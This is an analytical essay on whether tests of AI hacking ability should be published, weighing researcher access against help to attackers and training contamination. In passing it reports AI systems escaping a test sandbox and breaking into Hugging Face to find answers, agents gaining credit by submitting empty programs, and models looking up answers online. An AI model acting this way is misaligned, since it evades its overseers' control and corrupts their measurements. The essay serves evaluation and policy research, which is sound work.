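# Publishing tests of AI hacking ability when the test tasks could help attackers

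## What these tests contain and what publishing one releases

An offensive-capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can attack computer systems in a controlled setting. The AI system is usually an agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, read the output and try again. Researchers give the agent a vulnerable target and an objective, such as reading a protected file, and a program checks whether the agent achieved it. Universities, companies and government institutes have built large numbers of these tasks, many of which are free to download. Publishing a test's files lets other laboratories repeat it, but the files can also show criminals how to attack the software in the test, and they can end up in the training data of later models. The people who build and use the tests therefore disagree about how much of each one to publish.

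### Flaws, exploits and test formats

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let an attacker do something its owner never meant to allow. An exploit is code or input that uses such a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes skill and often a lot of time. For this reason, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) call a vulnerability "not yet an attack" in *ExploitGym*, a set of tests devoted to this step.

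Security specialists also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the people able to fix it do not yet know of. NIST's *zero day attack*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, describes the matching attack as one on "a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". An n-day vulnerability is already public, usually with a fix available. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. Many machines run for weeks without the fix, and attackers can use the fix itself to locate the flaw. Test builders draw heavily on n-days. For instance, the AI Security Institute's *CyberGym* page describes a collection of 1,507 tasks from historical vulnerabilities in 188 large software projects.

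A publicly known flaw normally gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue that the US Department of Homeland Security sponsors. The entry contains an identifier, a brief description and some references, but no fix or detailed technical account. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that "any public discussion of vulnerability information may help a hacker", but says the benefits outweigh the risks. The dispute over AI test tasks is a version of this old argument, but the tasks contain far more detail than a CVE entry.

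Evaluators run the agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside, but sandboxes sometimes fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the test's solutions, Carter Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS. So even unpublished answers are not completely safe from the models being tested.

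In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a format taken from human hacking contests, the agent must retrieve a secret string, the flag, that only a successful attack can reach. A cyber range is a larger test in which the agent has to work through a simulated network machine by machine. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has one with 32 steps that it thinks would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-guarded network. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of the argument about publication concerns benchmarks, because a benchmark is only useful for comparison if more than one group can run it.

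### Who runs the tests, and why

Developers, users and independent evaluators rely on AI evaluations to follow trends in what models can do and to inform decisions, according to Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. The largest developers use them partly to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk and sets thresholds for extra precautions. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the thresholds typically cover two capabilities: significantly helping people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an attack from beginning to end without human help. Firms often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release.

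Some of their evidence comes from public benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks that Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have all cited in documents describing their models. European law is another reason to test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists model evaluations among the four duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, counts cyber offence among the risks in the accompanying code of practice.

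Governments also run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses such tests to compare Chinese models with American ones. It estimated the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from one benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks. A June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process and to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that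 the White House had finalised the voluntary testing framework by early August.

Corporate security teams want to know what a new model could do to their networks and whether they can safely use it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that older tests are now a poor guide to both questions. Those tests are saturated, meaning that top models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Test builders have responded with harder tasks in more realistic settings. These tasks measure more, but they are also closer to real attacks, so publishing them takes more care than publishing the staged puzzles they replace.

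### The parts of a task

A team that wants to test whether an agent can exploit an old flaw in an open-source program has to rebuild the version that contained the flaw, get it running in a sandbox, write instructions for the agent and decide what counts as success. Zhang, Ji and colleagues did this in *BountyBench* for 40 flaws in 25 real systems, each of which had already earned someone a reward from the software's owners. One flaw let any user delete another user's project. For each flaw, they set up the servers and databases, reproduced the problem from the original report, wrote an exploit and checked that a patch stopped it. They also added tests to confirm that the program still worked, and reviewed one another's code throughout. They call the process "highly labor-intensive". Anyone who downloads a finished task can use it for any purpose without repeating that work.

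A task of this kind has eight parts that its authors can publish or hold back separately.

The score is the share of tasks a model solved, and it may be reported with the cost and time taken. Researchers use it to track progress and compare models. The most an attacker learns from it is which model to try first.

The method is how the evaluators ran the model: which tools it had, how many attempts it got, how much computing it could use, and whether the developer had switched off its safeguards. A score is hard to interpret without these details. On the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the largest budget allowed, 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so a smaller budget would have made the same model look weaker. An attacker could copy the arrangement of prompts and tools that worked best. Musheno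 wants developers to disclose enough about their methods for auditors to do their work, without giving instructions that would enable misuse. That seems achievable for most method sections, which can describe a setup fully without identifying a flaw.

The task description contains the agent's instructions and any information the task authors give it about the flaw. Planning notes can contain more detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that task authors also outline the steps to a solution and mark the hard ones. Researchers need the description to judge what the task measures. Zhang and colleagues vary the amount of guidance, so the same flaw can test whether an agent can find an unknown weakness or exploit a known one, and a score means something different in each case. The description also shows attackers where the weak spot is. This helps them little if a CVE entry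 already identifies it, and more if the task authors have added their own analysis. Some task packages also include the patch, which Xiao and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug".

The next component is the vulnerable environment, which is a running copy of the flawed software with everything it needs around it. AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* post, which announces a free toolkit for building hacking tests, describes environments as the core component of an evaluation and says that differences in how teams build them make results hard to reproduce. Other groups need the environment to check a published result or to run a newer model on the same task. CyberGym's full dataset is a 236-gigabyte download that is open to anyone. An environment gives an attacker a practice target that somebody else has built and debugged, where mistakes alert nobody.

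Many tasks supply an input that triggers the flaw, typically by crashing the program. Researchers can use it to confirm that the flaw is present in their copy and to test exploitation separately from discovery. Xiao and colleagues stress that such an input "is not yet an exploit", though they rank producing the input among the hardest steps towards an exploit. In their tests, Claude Mythos Preview worked from 18 security patches for the Firefox browser and produced crashing inputs for 14 and exploits for eight. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model from the same developer, produced crashing inputs for 11 and exploits for two. With a published triggering input, an attacker would not have to search for the flaw, but the rest of the work would still depend on their own skill or that of the model they had access to.

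The automatic checker decides whether the attack worked. In BountyBench's exploitation tasks, an attack counts only if it succeeds on the flawed version of the program and fails on the patched one. Outsiders who have the checker can look for loopholes that would let a model score without completing the task. The checker also helps an attacker who wants a machine to make thousands of attempts and needs to know which succeeded, though it is almost no use to someone attacking by hand. Checkers can also be reused in other projects. Xiao and colleagues used the checker from an earlier Firefox project directly in their new study.

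Task writers keep a reference solution, a working answer that proves the task can be solved. Without it, a failure caused by a broken setup can be mistaken for a lack of ability in the model. The AI Security Institute's *Configuration Validation* guide describes a change to Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, that made many tasks impossible to solve. Teams that routinely ran their reference solutions would have noticed at once, while others might have found out only in the middle of an evaluation.

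The reference solution is usually the most valuable part for an attacker, because in this field it is often a working exploit. Its value depends on the target. The public package documented on the AI Security Institute's *Cybench* page includes a runnable solution for each challenge that has one, but these challenges are contest exercises, and an exploit for a program written as a puzzle doesn't give access to anyone's real computer. An exploit for a recent browser flaw, however, may work on every machine that still lacks the fix, perhaps with some adaptation.

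Transcripts are the full record of what an agent wrote and did during a task. They show why a model succeeded and whether it cheated. CAISI, for example, used them to catch models looking up answers online. A transcript of a successful attack also contains the exploit, along with the failed attempts and reasoning that led to it, so withholding reference solutions protects very little if a team publishes its successful transcripts.

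### Three routes to harm

In the simplest case, a person reads the published material and learns from it. Reference solutions, transcripts and triggering inputs matter most here. The relevant measure is counterfactual uplift, the help an attacker gains from a publication beyond what was already available. Musheno asks for the same comparison when judging an AI model, namely how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given the tools that actor already has. The uplift from a published exploit varies by reader. A novice might gain an ability they lacked, while an expert team saves some working days. Neither gains much if the same exploit has been on the web for years.

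Published test material can also cause harm if a model trains on it. Developers collect training data from public websites and code repositories, so descriptions, solutions and transcripts may all end up in a later model's training data. For this reason, METR asks authors who store task code on the hosting service GitHub to keep it private. One consequence is training contamination, where test material in the training data inflates the model's score and the benchmark stops measuring what it should. The model may also learn the technique and pass it on to users who could not have followed the original text. Solution contamination is a separate problem in which the model finds the answer during the test, for example online, instead of solving the task.

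The easiest risk to overlook is that the environment and checker can be used to train a model to hack. A developer can have a model attempt a task repeatedly, use the checker to identify each success, and adjust the model to make whatever worked more likely next time. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model finds its own solutions, so nobody has to supply them. A release with every exploit removed looks harmless to a human reader, but it can still provide all the tasks and feedback needed for this training.

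There is little public evidence that anyone has used a published hacking benchmark in this way. Musheno observes that AI development favours skills that are easy to validate, and he offers this as one reason why cyber threats have arrived sooner than others, but he is describing training in general, not the use of any particular benchmark. Slater's agents had extra training before they passed the public tests, but his account to Axios does not specify what that training used. The mechanism is still sound, and deleting a benchmark's answers would not block it. Deletion limits what people and text-trained models can pick up, but it does not prevent training by trial and reward.

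### Three positions and four questions

Those who favour publishing want the whole test made public so that anyone can repeat it, find its mistakes and use it for defence. Those who favour withholding would restrict the tasks to developers, governments or a small group of evaluators, as the classified American process does. Others would publish some components or tasks and keep the rest private or under gated access, where only applicants who are approved or who accept conditions can get them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), for example, has 18 public tasks and a private test set.

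They disagree on four questions. One is whether published tasks give human attackers meaningful help they wouldn't otherwise have, since the flaws are mostly public and capable models can increasingly write exploits themselves. Another is whether the norms for disclosing vulnerabilities fit test tasks. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maintainer first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. An n-day in a benchmark may already have been through that process, but the process was designed for reports of flaws, not for flaws packaged with a running target and a checker.

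They also disagree about how often published tasks reach AI models, in training or during a test, and whether this contamination only makes the score unreliable or also makes the model more dangerous. If the tasks stay private, outsiders have to decide whether to believe a score they cannot reproduce, and who should hold the tasks when the developer being tested has an interest in the result.

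## The case for publishing the tests in full

Researchers who release a whole test usually defend the decision in a short ethics statement at the end of the paper. They and their allies argue that defenders and policymakers need measurements of AI hacking ability that they can check, that most of the material in the tests is already public, and that attackers who want such tests can build them. They also argue that if outsiders have no tests of their own, the companies that sell the models hold most of the evidence about what those models can do.

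### Measurements that outsiders can check

Developers, governments and security teams that act on a headline score depend on scoring details that the score leaves out. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. An early version of its scoring rule gave partial credit to any exploit that compiled, and agents earned that credit by submitting empty programs. On the repair task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but it did so while keeping the contract working for ordinary users in only 1.1%. A rule that counted only blocked attacks would have ranked it first.

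Huang and colleagues caught these problems themselves, but outsiders found other errors because they could examine the tests. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain-security company, reviewed EVMbench, a smart-contract benchmark that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm had released openly. It reported invalid entries and a risk that models had already seen the material in training. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes defects in another benchmark that were subtle enough to "produce believable numbers".

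Checks like these need material that researchers often don't publish. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers on AI-driven attacks. Many reused public hacking exercises. Of the benchmarks that researchers built themselves, only one was available to outsiders. Two more listed CVEs from which another team could have rebuilt them, and three gave only broad categories of attack.

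An opponent can answer that checking a test doesn't require its exploits. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, give agents a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, along with the patch and an automatic checker, but no worked solution. They released the code and environments, which other researchers have since reused. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), for instance, uses the benchmark to examine what a test misses if it ends when the agent chooses to stop, without releasing the exploits its agents wrote. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* also held back its full set of attacks until final publication, because others could repurpose them.

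Answer keys contain mistakes too. Huang and colleagues had a commercial AI model label their 541 cases, then checked the labels by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies. An agent gets credit for finding a flaw only if it names both the right type and the right function, so any remaining wrong label would make a correct answer count as a failure. Outsiders can't look for these errors without seeing the labels, which is a good reason to publish the labels. It is a weaker reason to publish working exploits, although running the exploit is often the surest way to settle a doubtful case.

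### A result that nobody could check

An early dispute shows what can go wrong when the material stays private. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known flaws. Nine other models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none of them, though the scanners could not run on several of the targets.

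The set contained 15 flaws in open-source software, mostly in websites and web applications. The agent was written in 91 lines of code and could run commands, browse websites and search the web. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. When the researchers removed the CVE description, the agent exploited only one flaw. They concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and suggested that an "emergent capability" might explain its lead over the other models.

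The researchers showed their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI explicitly asked them not to release their prompts. They left the prompt out of the public version and offered it on request, noting that other papers in machine learning and security also withhold details for ethical reasons. They listed the flaws, so another team could have rebuilt the targets, but they published neither the agent's code nor the transcripts of its runs. In the same paper, they complained that it was hard to understand why another group's hacking agent had done much worse than theirs, because that group had not released the details.

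Ten days later the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He had searched for the flaws online and found public exploits for 11 of them, most only a few lines long and all linked from the US government's vulnerability database. He argued that the agent, which could search the web, had probably found and adapted existing exploits instead of working them out. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied.

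Fang and colleagues had stressed that 11 of their flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those. This rules out memory as the explanation, but an agent with web search could still look up an exploit. The sharp drop in the agent's success without the CVE description is also inconclusive, because it would happen whether the agent reasoned from the description or used it to find an exploit. Rohlf's own trial is weak evidence too, because it covered a single flaw, tried by hand without the agent that Fang and colleagues had built.

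The transcripts would have settled much of this, because they would show which pages the agent opened before each success. OpenAI's request, as Fang and colleagues describe it, covered only the prompts. Rohlf thought releasing everything would have put nobody at risk, and withholding it only deprived defenders of information, since "bad actors are already in possession of similar tools". He was probably right about the risk for the 11 flaws with public exploits, but a transcript for one of the other four might have contained its first public working exploit.

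No one seems to have independently reproduced the 87% result. The same group's follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), tested teams of agents on 14 other flaws. Lee and Brumley cite CVE-Bench, a later benchmark of web flaws on which the best agents scored up to 13%, but its tasks were different, so the lower score doesn't refute the earlier one. The 87% figure has become a standard citation. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) both repeat it without mentioning there that it counts the best of five attempts.

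Models have since far exceeded GPT-4's score. Rohlf had said that a true test would give the model the CVE description and no internet access. Xiao and colleagues came close to that in their n-day study of June 2026, in which the models had no internet access but did receive the patch. The study included 21 flaws in the core of Windows that became public after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Rohlf's wider claim, that it was false to call AI models dangerous for cybersecurity, was about the models of 2024 and no longer holds. His complaint about the evidence is still valid, because a later model's success is not evidence of how GPT-4 got its score.

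### Material that is already public

Rohlf's search also supports the second premise, that the tests mostly repackage what anyone can find. Huang and colleagues make this argument most fully. They built CyberChainBench from DeFiHackLabs, a public repository in which volunteers have reproduced 690 real smart-contract exploits as runnable code. In their ethics statement, they argue that releasing the reference exploits gives attackers "no non-public uplift" because the incidents are all public and every target contract is "patched, abandoned, or drained". They add that two of their three tasks, finding flaws and repairing them, produce results that defenders can use directly, and that showing a flaw is exploitable helps defenders decide what to fix first.

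In *HackWorld*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. All 36 of their exercises come from public collections of CTF tasks. They concede that the benchmark could inform offensive tools, and that future models may do far better than the best agent in their main comparison, which solved 11.1% of the tasks. They publish anyway because researchers and policymakers need to know what these agents can do, other teams have already released similar frameworks, and the exercises run in closed containers instead of against live systems.

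These reasons are not equally good. Containers protect bystanders during the test but don't limit what readers do with the published files. Precedent can justify almost anything if each new benchmark goes slightly further than the last and becomes a precedent for the next. These weaknesses hardly matter for HackWorld, because its targets are old contest puzzles whose solutions have been online for years. The same reasons would be much less convincing for a benchmark of recent browser flaws.

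The main objection is that a public flaw is different from a public exploit. For each flaw in ExploitBench, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit against the version of V8 then in use, even if the flaw is already known. Google would have little reason to pay that if the exploit were easy to build from public information. Lee and Brumley also seem to make this distinction. They posted the transcripts of publicly available models, only one of which built a complete exploit, and for only one flaw. In their release notice, they do not mention the transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale and built complete exploits for 18 of the 41 flaws.

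CyberChainBench avoids this objection because its exploits were public. A stronger objection to it is that smart contracts often share code, so an exploit for a drained contract may still work on a similar one that holds money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used the same repository for SCONE-bench, which scores agents by how much simulated money they steal. On one task, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it went on to attack many other contracts with the same weakness. Patching can protect only some contracts. Owners can replace the code in just 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench, so the safety of the rest depends on their being abandoned or empty.

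Huang and colleagues could fairly reply that attackers can already copy the same exploits from DeFiHackLabs. That answers the worry about the exploits, but it applies less to the team's additions, which include labels for the cause and location of each flaw and a system that lets an agent test an attack, see the profit and try again.

### Attackers can build their own

Xiao, Killian and colleagues acknowledge that SCONE-bench could help thieves as well as defenders, but they released it because attackers "already have strong financial incentives to build these tools independently", while developers could use the benchmark to test their smart contracts before putting money in them. One of their experiments shows that an attacker would need little money to find new flaws. In October 2025 they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, in simulation, for a total of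 $3,476. It found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694. A real attacker independently exploited one of these flaws four days after its discovery and took about $1,000.

Smart contracts are an unusually easy case, however. An attacker can tell that an exploit works because the balance goes up, and anyone can copy the state of the blockchain to practise on. Browsers and operating systems have no such signal, and it takes skill to build a checker that an agent cannot fool. ExploitBench repeats each check three times, with the computer's memory arranged differently each time. Its checker gave no credit in 429 cases where agents submitted attacks containing fixed memory addresses, which can work in one arrangement and fail in the next. Lee and Brumley observe that developers increasingly use benchmarks as a source of rewards in training, and they designed theirs to serve for both training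 and testing. A group that wanted to train a hacking model would save much work by downloading it.

Supporters can answer that the groups most able to train such a model, including states and the largest criminal organisations, can also pay people to build tasks, so withholding the tests would mainly hurt universities and small security teams. This seems right about the best-funded attackers, but it is less convincing about groups with some computing power and little expertise, because a finished set of tasks could enable them to train a model they otherwise couldn't.

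How much defenders gain depends on how they use the tests. Lee and Brumley suggest sorting incoming bug reports by their graded scale, so that a team first patches the flaws an agent can take furthest towards a full attack. This is useful even if the agent cannot write the patch, which matters because agents have been worse at repair than at attack. The best setup in CyberChainBench scored 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on repair, although the two tasks used different subsets of the cases.

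### Evidence in the hands of the seller

Developers who test their own models on private tasks choose the tasks, run them and decide what to report. Anyone with access to the model, including competitors, customers and academics with no stake in the result, can run a published benchmark. Supporters can also cite the GPT-4 dispute, in which the company that asked the researchers to withhold their prompts also sold the model.

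Some developers want public tests as well. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. They call for more "high-quality, publicly-available benchmarks" built by specialists, and released the full SCONE-bench software and data with their post.

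But publishing the tasks doesn't give outsiders access to an unreleased model. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Readers still had to trust that the company ran the tests as described and that the two academics checked them properly.

Even so, this arrangement was better for readers than having only a company's word. Lee and Brumley report complete exploits for 18 flaws, while Cheng and colleagues report 21. Readers can trace the difference to additional runs, included only in the higher figure, in which the test software nudged the model to keep going or to finish in time. Outsiders can also run the published tasks on later models as they become widely available. Cheng and colleagues expected that to happen within six to 12 months for models as capable as Mythos Preview. A government institute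 could provide some of the same independence while keeping the tasks private, so this premise supports independent testing more strongly than it supports publication.

### Whether openness reduces risk on balance

Someone could accept all four premises and still think publishing does more harm than good. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, weighed the benefits against the harms in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), a post written at the request of ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. He argues that sharing tasks, results and frank accounts of what AI agents can and cannot do significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI.

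Christiano's main reason is that underestimating AI is dangerous. A developer who thinks a model is weak will spend too little on precautions, such as protecting it from theft. Governments tend to respond to demonstrated capabilities, so they will act late if the demonstrations stay private. Even a cautious developer can fail by wrongly assuming, for example, that a model cannot tell a test from the real world. He thinks a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

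He concedes that publishing has a downside, which is faster AI progress. People who learn that models are better than they thought may invest more, and researchers can use good tests to see what to improve. He expects this harm to be fairly small. The people pushing progress hardest already know the models well, so published information mostly informs everyone else. Extra investment now also uses up easy gains that would otherwise come later, when he thinks time to prepare will be more valuable. His self-described "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

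He also argues that better agents are themselves good for safety, because they work through steps that people can read and check. That depends on how developers build them. Heavy training by trial and reward could produce agents whose real reasoning is harder to follow, which would greatly weaken this argument. The argument about underestimation doesn't depend on this one.

Christiano's estimate does not apply directly to hacking tests. He was writing mainly about the risk of AI systems taking control from people, and the downside he weighed was faster progress. He did not count help to criminals, which is the main downside of publishing a working exploit. His reasoning applies well to scores, task descriptions and accounts of how agents succeed or fail, and he thought ARC Evals should eventually share far more than it did, including transcripts. It supports releasing reference solutions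 much less. He also expected openness to matter most in the few years after he wrote, while people could still be badly surprised by what AI could do. Several published studies have now shown that models can write serious exploits, so another open benchmark would probably do less to correct underestimates of AI than it would have in 2023.

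## The case for withholding the tests

The case for withholding hacking tests starts with help to criminals, the harm that Christiano left out of his estimate. Published task files would save attackers the work of finding, assembling and debugging scattered material. Strong models now pass the easy tests, so researchers learn most from tests that closely resemble real attacks, and those tests would also help attackers most. Because a team can't recall a published test, withholding it at first keeps both options open. Meanwhile, the team can report scores, which may be all most readers need.

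These arguments come from philosophy and biosecurity as well as computer security. Many evaluators who withhold their hacking tests do so for a different reason, which is to keep the tasks out of models' training data.

### Kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". It divides these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and several of its categories match parts of a test task.

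A data hazard comes from specific details, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A reference solution that works on software people still use is also a data hazard, and so is the transcript of a successful attack. An idea hazard can arise without such detail, because learning that something is possible can prompt a capable reader to try it. A score alone can do this if it is the first sign that a model can break a particular kind of target.

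An attention hazard arises when someone singles out the most potent of many ideas that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary "faces a vast search task" among ways of doing harm, so anyone who narrows the search helps the adversary. Benchmark developers narrow it when they go through old flaws and keep the ones they can reliably exploit.

The running environment and its checker come closest to what Bostrom calls an information infrastructure misuse hazard, where a system works as designed but serves a harmful purpose. He had government databases in mind, but a checker that confirms each successful break-in also fits, because it works as well for a criminal training a model as for a researcher testing one.

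On this analysis, deleting the reference solutions removes much of the data hazard but leaves the list of promising flaws and the practice target. The size of these hazards remains open, and Bostrom doesn't try to estimate it. He thinks the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard didn't exist, because ignorance has dangers too. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary may infer that whatever people hide is valuable. A team that publishes most of a benchmark and names the software in the missing tasks could tip off attackers in this way.

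### Publication cannot be undone

The AI company Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets rules for handling research that might speed up the development of very capable AI. It warns staff that "once public information has been shared, we cannot take it back". A published hacking test can't be taken back either, but a team that is unsure about publishing one can withhold it and decide later, after seeing whether users install the relevant patches or someone else publishes something similar.

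But tests are hard to keep secret. Conjecture calculated that if each of a company's 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping its secrets, the chance that all of them do is 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. Developers, contractors and government testers may all need access to a private benchmark, and a criminal who obtained it would have no reason to tell anyone. Another worry is that models have broken into Hugging Face in search of test solutions. Supporters of withholding can fairly reply that a leak to a few people usually does less damage than a release to everyone. Conjecture responded to the risk of leaks by keeping a written list of who knows each secret.

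Waiting also has a drawback, because tests go out of date. Irregular, a testing company that Axios describes as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* (December 2025) that top scores on the public benchmark Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. If Cybench's builders had waited two years to release it, other researchers would have received a test that the best models had mostly solved. The fact that a release can't be undone is therefore a good reason to delay a risky one, but a much weaker reason to withhold it permanently.

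### Scores without the tasks

A Google DeepMind study illustrates how much a team can report without releasing its tasks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then identified the stages of an attack that usually require the most time, money or skill, and tested the model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges covering those stages.

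The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and hiding who was responsible, but only 6.25% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that existing tests did not cover evasion well enough. A security team could act on those conclusions without seeing the challenges.

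It would have to take the advice on trust, though. The researchers suggest that the model may have done well at evasion because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. If so, the 40% partly reflects how they wrote the challenges. They also limited the model to 30 commands per challenge, and a higher limit might have raised its score, as larger budgets did on the AI Security Institute's ranges. Outsiders could check both possibilities if they had the tasks, but so could a single independent evaluator that readers trusted.

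Google DeepMind took the challenges from a "library of withheld CTFs" belonging to Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. Irregular has since built a harder private test in which models plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated organisations with simulated employees. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company designs the scenarios and which kinds of failure it records, but the scenarios "remain private and are not released externally". Irregular shares only aggregate findings from its private suites, although it promised to explain one example challenge in full.

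Both organisations give contamination as their reason. Rodriguez and colleagues chose unpublished challenges to reduce the risk that Gemini had trained on them, and Irregular wants to preserve the "diagnostic value" of its tests. This reason would justify hiding even a harmless puzzle, and it would no longer apply once every leading model could solve the test. So the secrecy of these tests is weak evidence that their owners think publication would help criminals.

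Some academic researchers do cite misuse. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses real vulnerabilities that were not public. It provides anonymised outcomes but leaves out the targets, exploit instructions, patches and transcripts "to reduce misuse and premature disclosure". *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find flaws in 13 open-source applications. The researchers discovered 23 new vulnerabilities while building and running it. The paper releases the environments and checks, but withholds the agents' exploits, the run logs and most of the reference vulnerabilities, because these would give an attacker a working exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute also keeps a test set private.

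### Packaging as a form of help

Supporters of withholding argue that public facts can be more dangerous collected than scattered. Experience with ordinary hacking tools supports them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) observes that finding a flaw in a high-value target and writing an exploit for it can take years, but that the exploit becomes widely available once someone packages it into an attack framework. The BountyBench team's account of its own work suggests that a benchmark can also save an attacker a good deal of effort.

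*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a test of how well AI systems investigate security incidents, takes the opposite view and releases its data and agent. The paper accepts that criminals could adapt the agent, but considers the risk low because hacking benchmarks and agents are already public and criminals may obtain similar technology covertly. This argument is reasonable for a defensive tool that adds little to what attackers already have. But like HackWorld's similar argument, it wouldn't cover exploits with no public equivalent.

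Packaging may also matter less as AI improves. Much of the work of packaging a task is installing old software and getting it to run, and capable coding agents can do more and more of that. Reliable checkers like ExploitBench's are still hard to build. If this is right, the environments are becoming less valuable to attackers, while good checkers remain valuable, at least for training models.

### Harder tests and more harmful releases

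*AgentCyberRange* (2026) illustrates the worry that informative tests are dangerous. Its tasks include flaws that were unknown until its authors reported them to the developers. In some cases they waited for a fix before adding the task. They value these tasks because no exploit material is public, so a model has to reason from limited information instead of recalling an answer. The lack of public material also means that a published solution would be the first exploit for that flaw that many attackers had seen.

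Irregular goes further by testing models on real phones, routers, databases and hosted services with their normal defences switched on. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. In one challenge, a model combined several flaws into a new attack and gained access to private information on a mobile device. The company is reporting its initial findings to the affected vendors. It notes that a flaw in a current, widely used component can affect many systems that rely on it.

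These examples fit the premise, but a difficult task isn't always a dangerous one. Irregular's "Atomic Tasks" include challenges built on custom network protocols and cryptography. Models scored near zero on the hardest of these tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn, so the tasks clearly separated weaker models from stronger ones. Yet an exploit for a protocol that exists only in a test doesn't give an attacker access to a real network.

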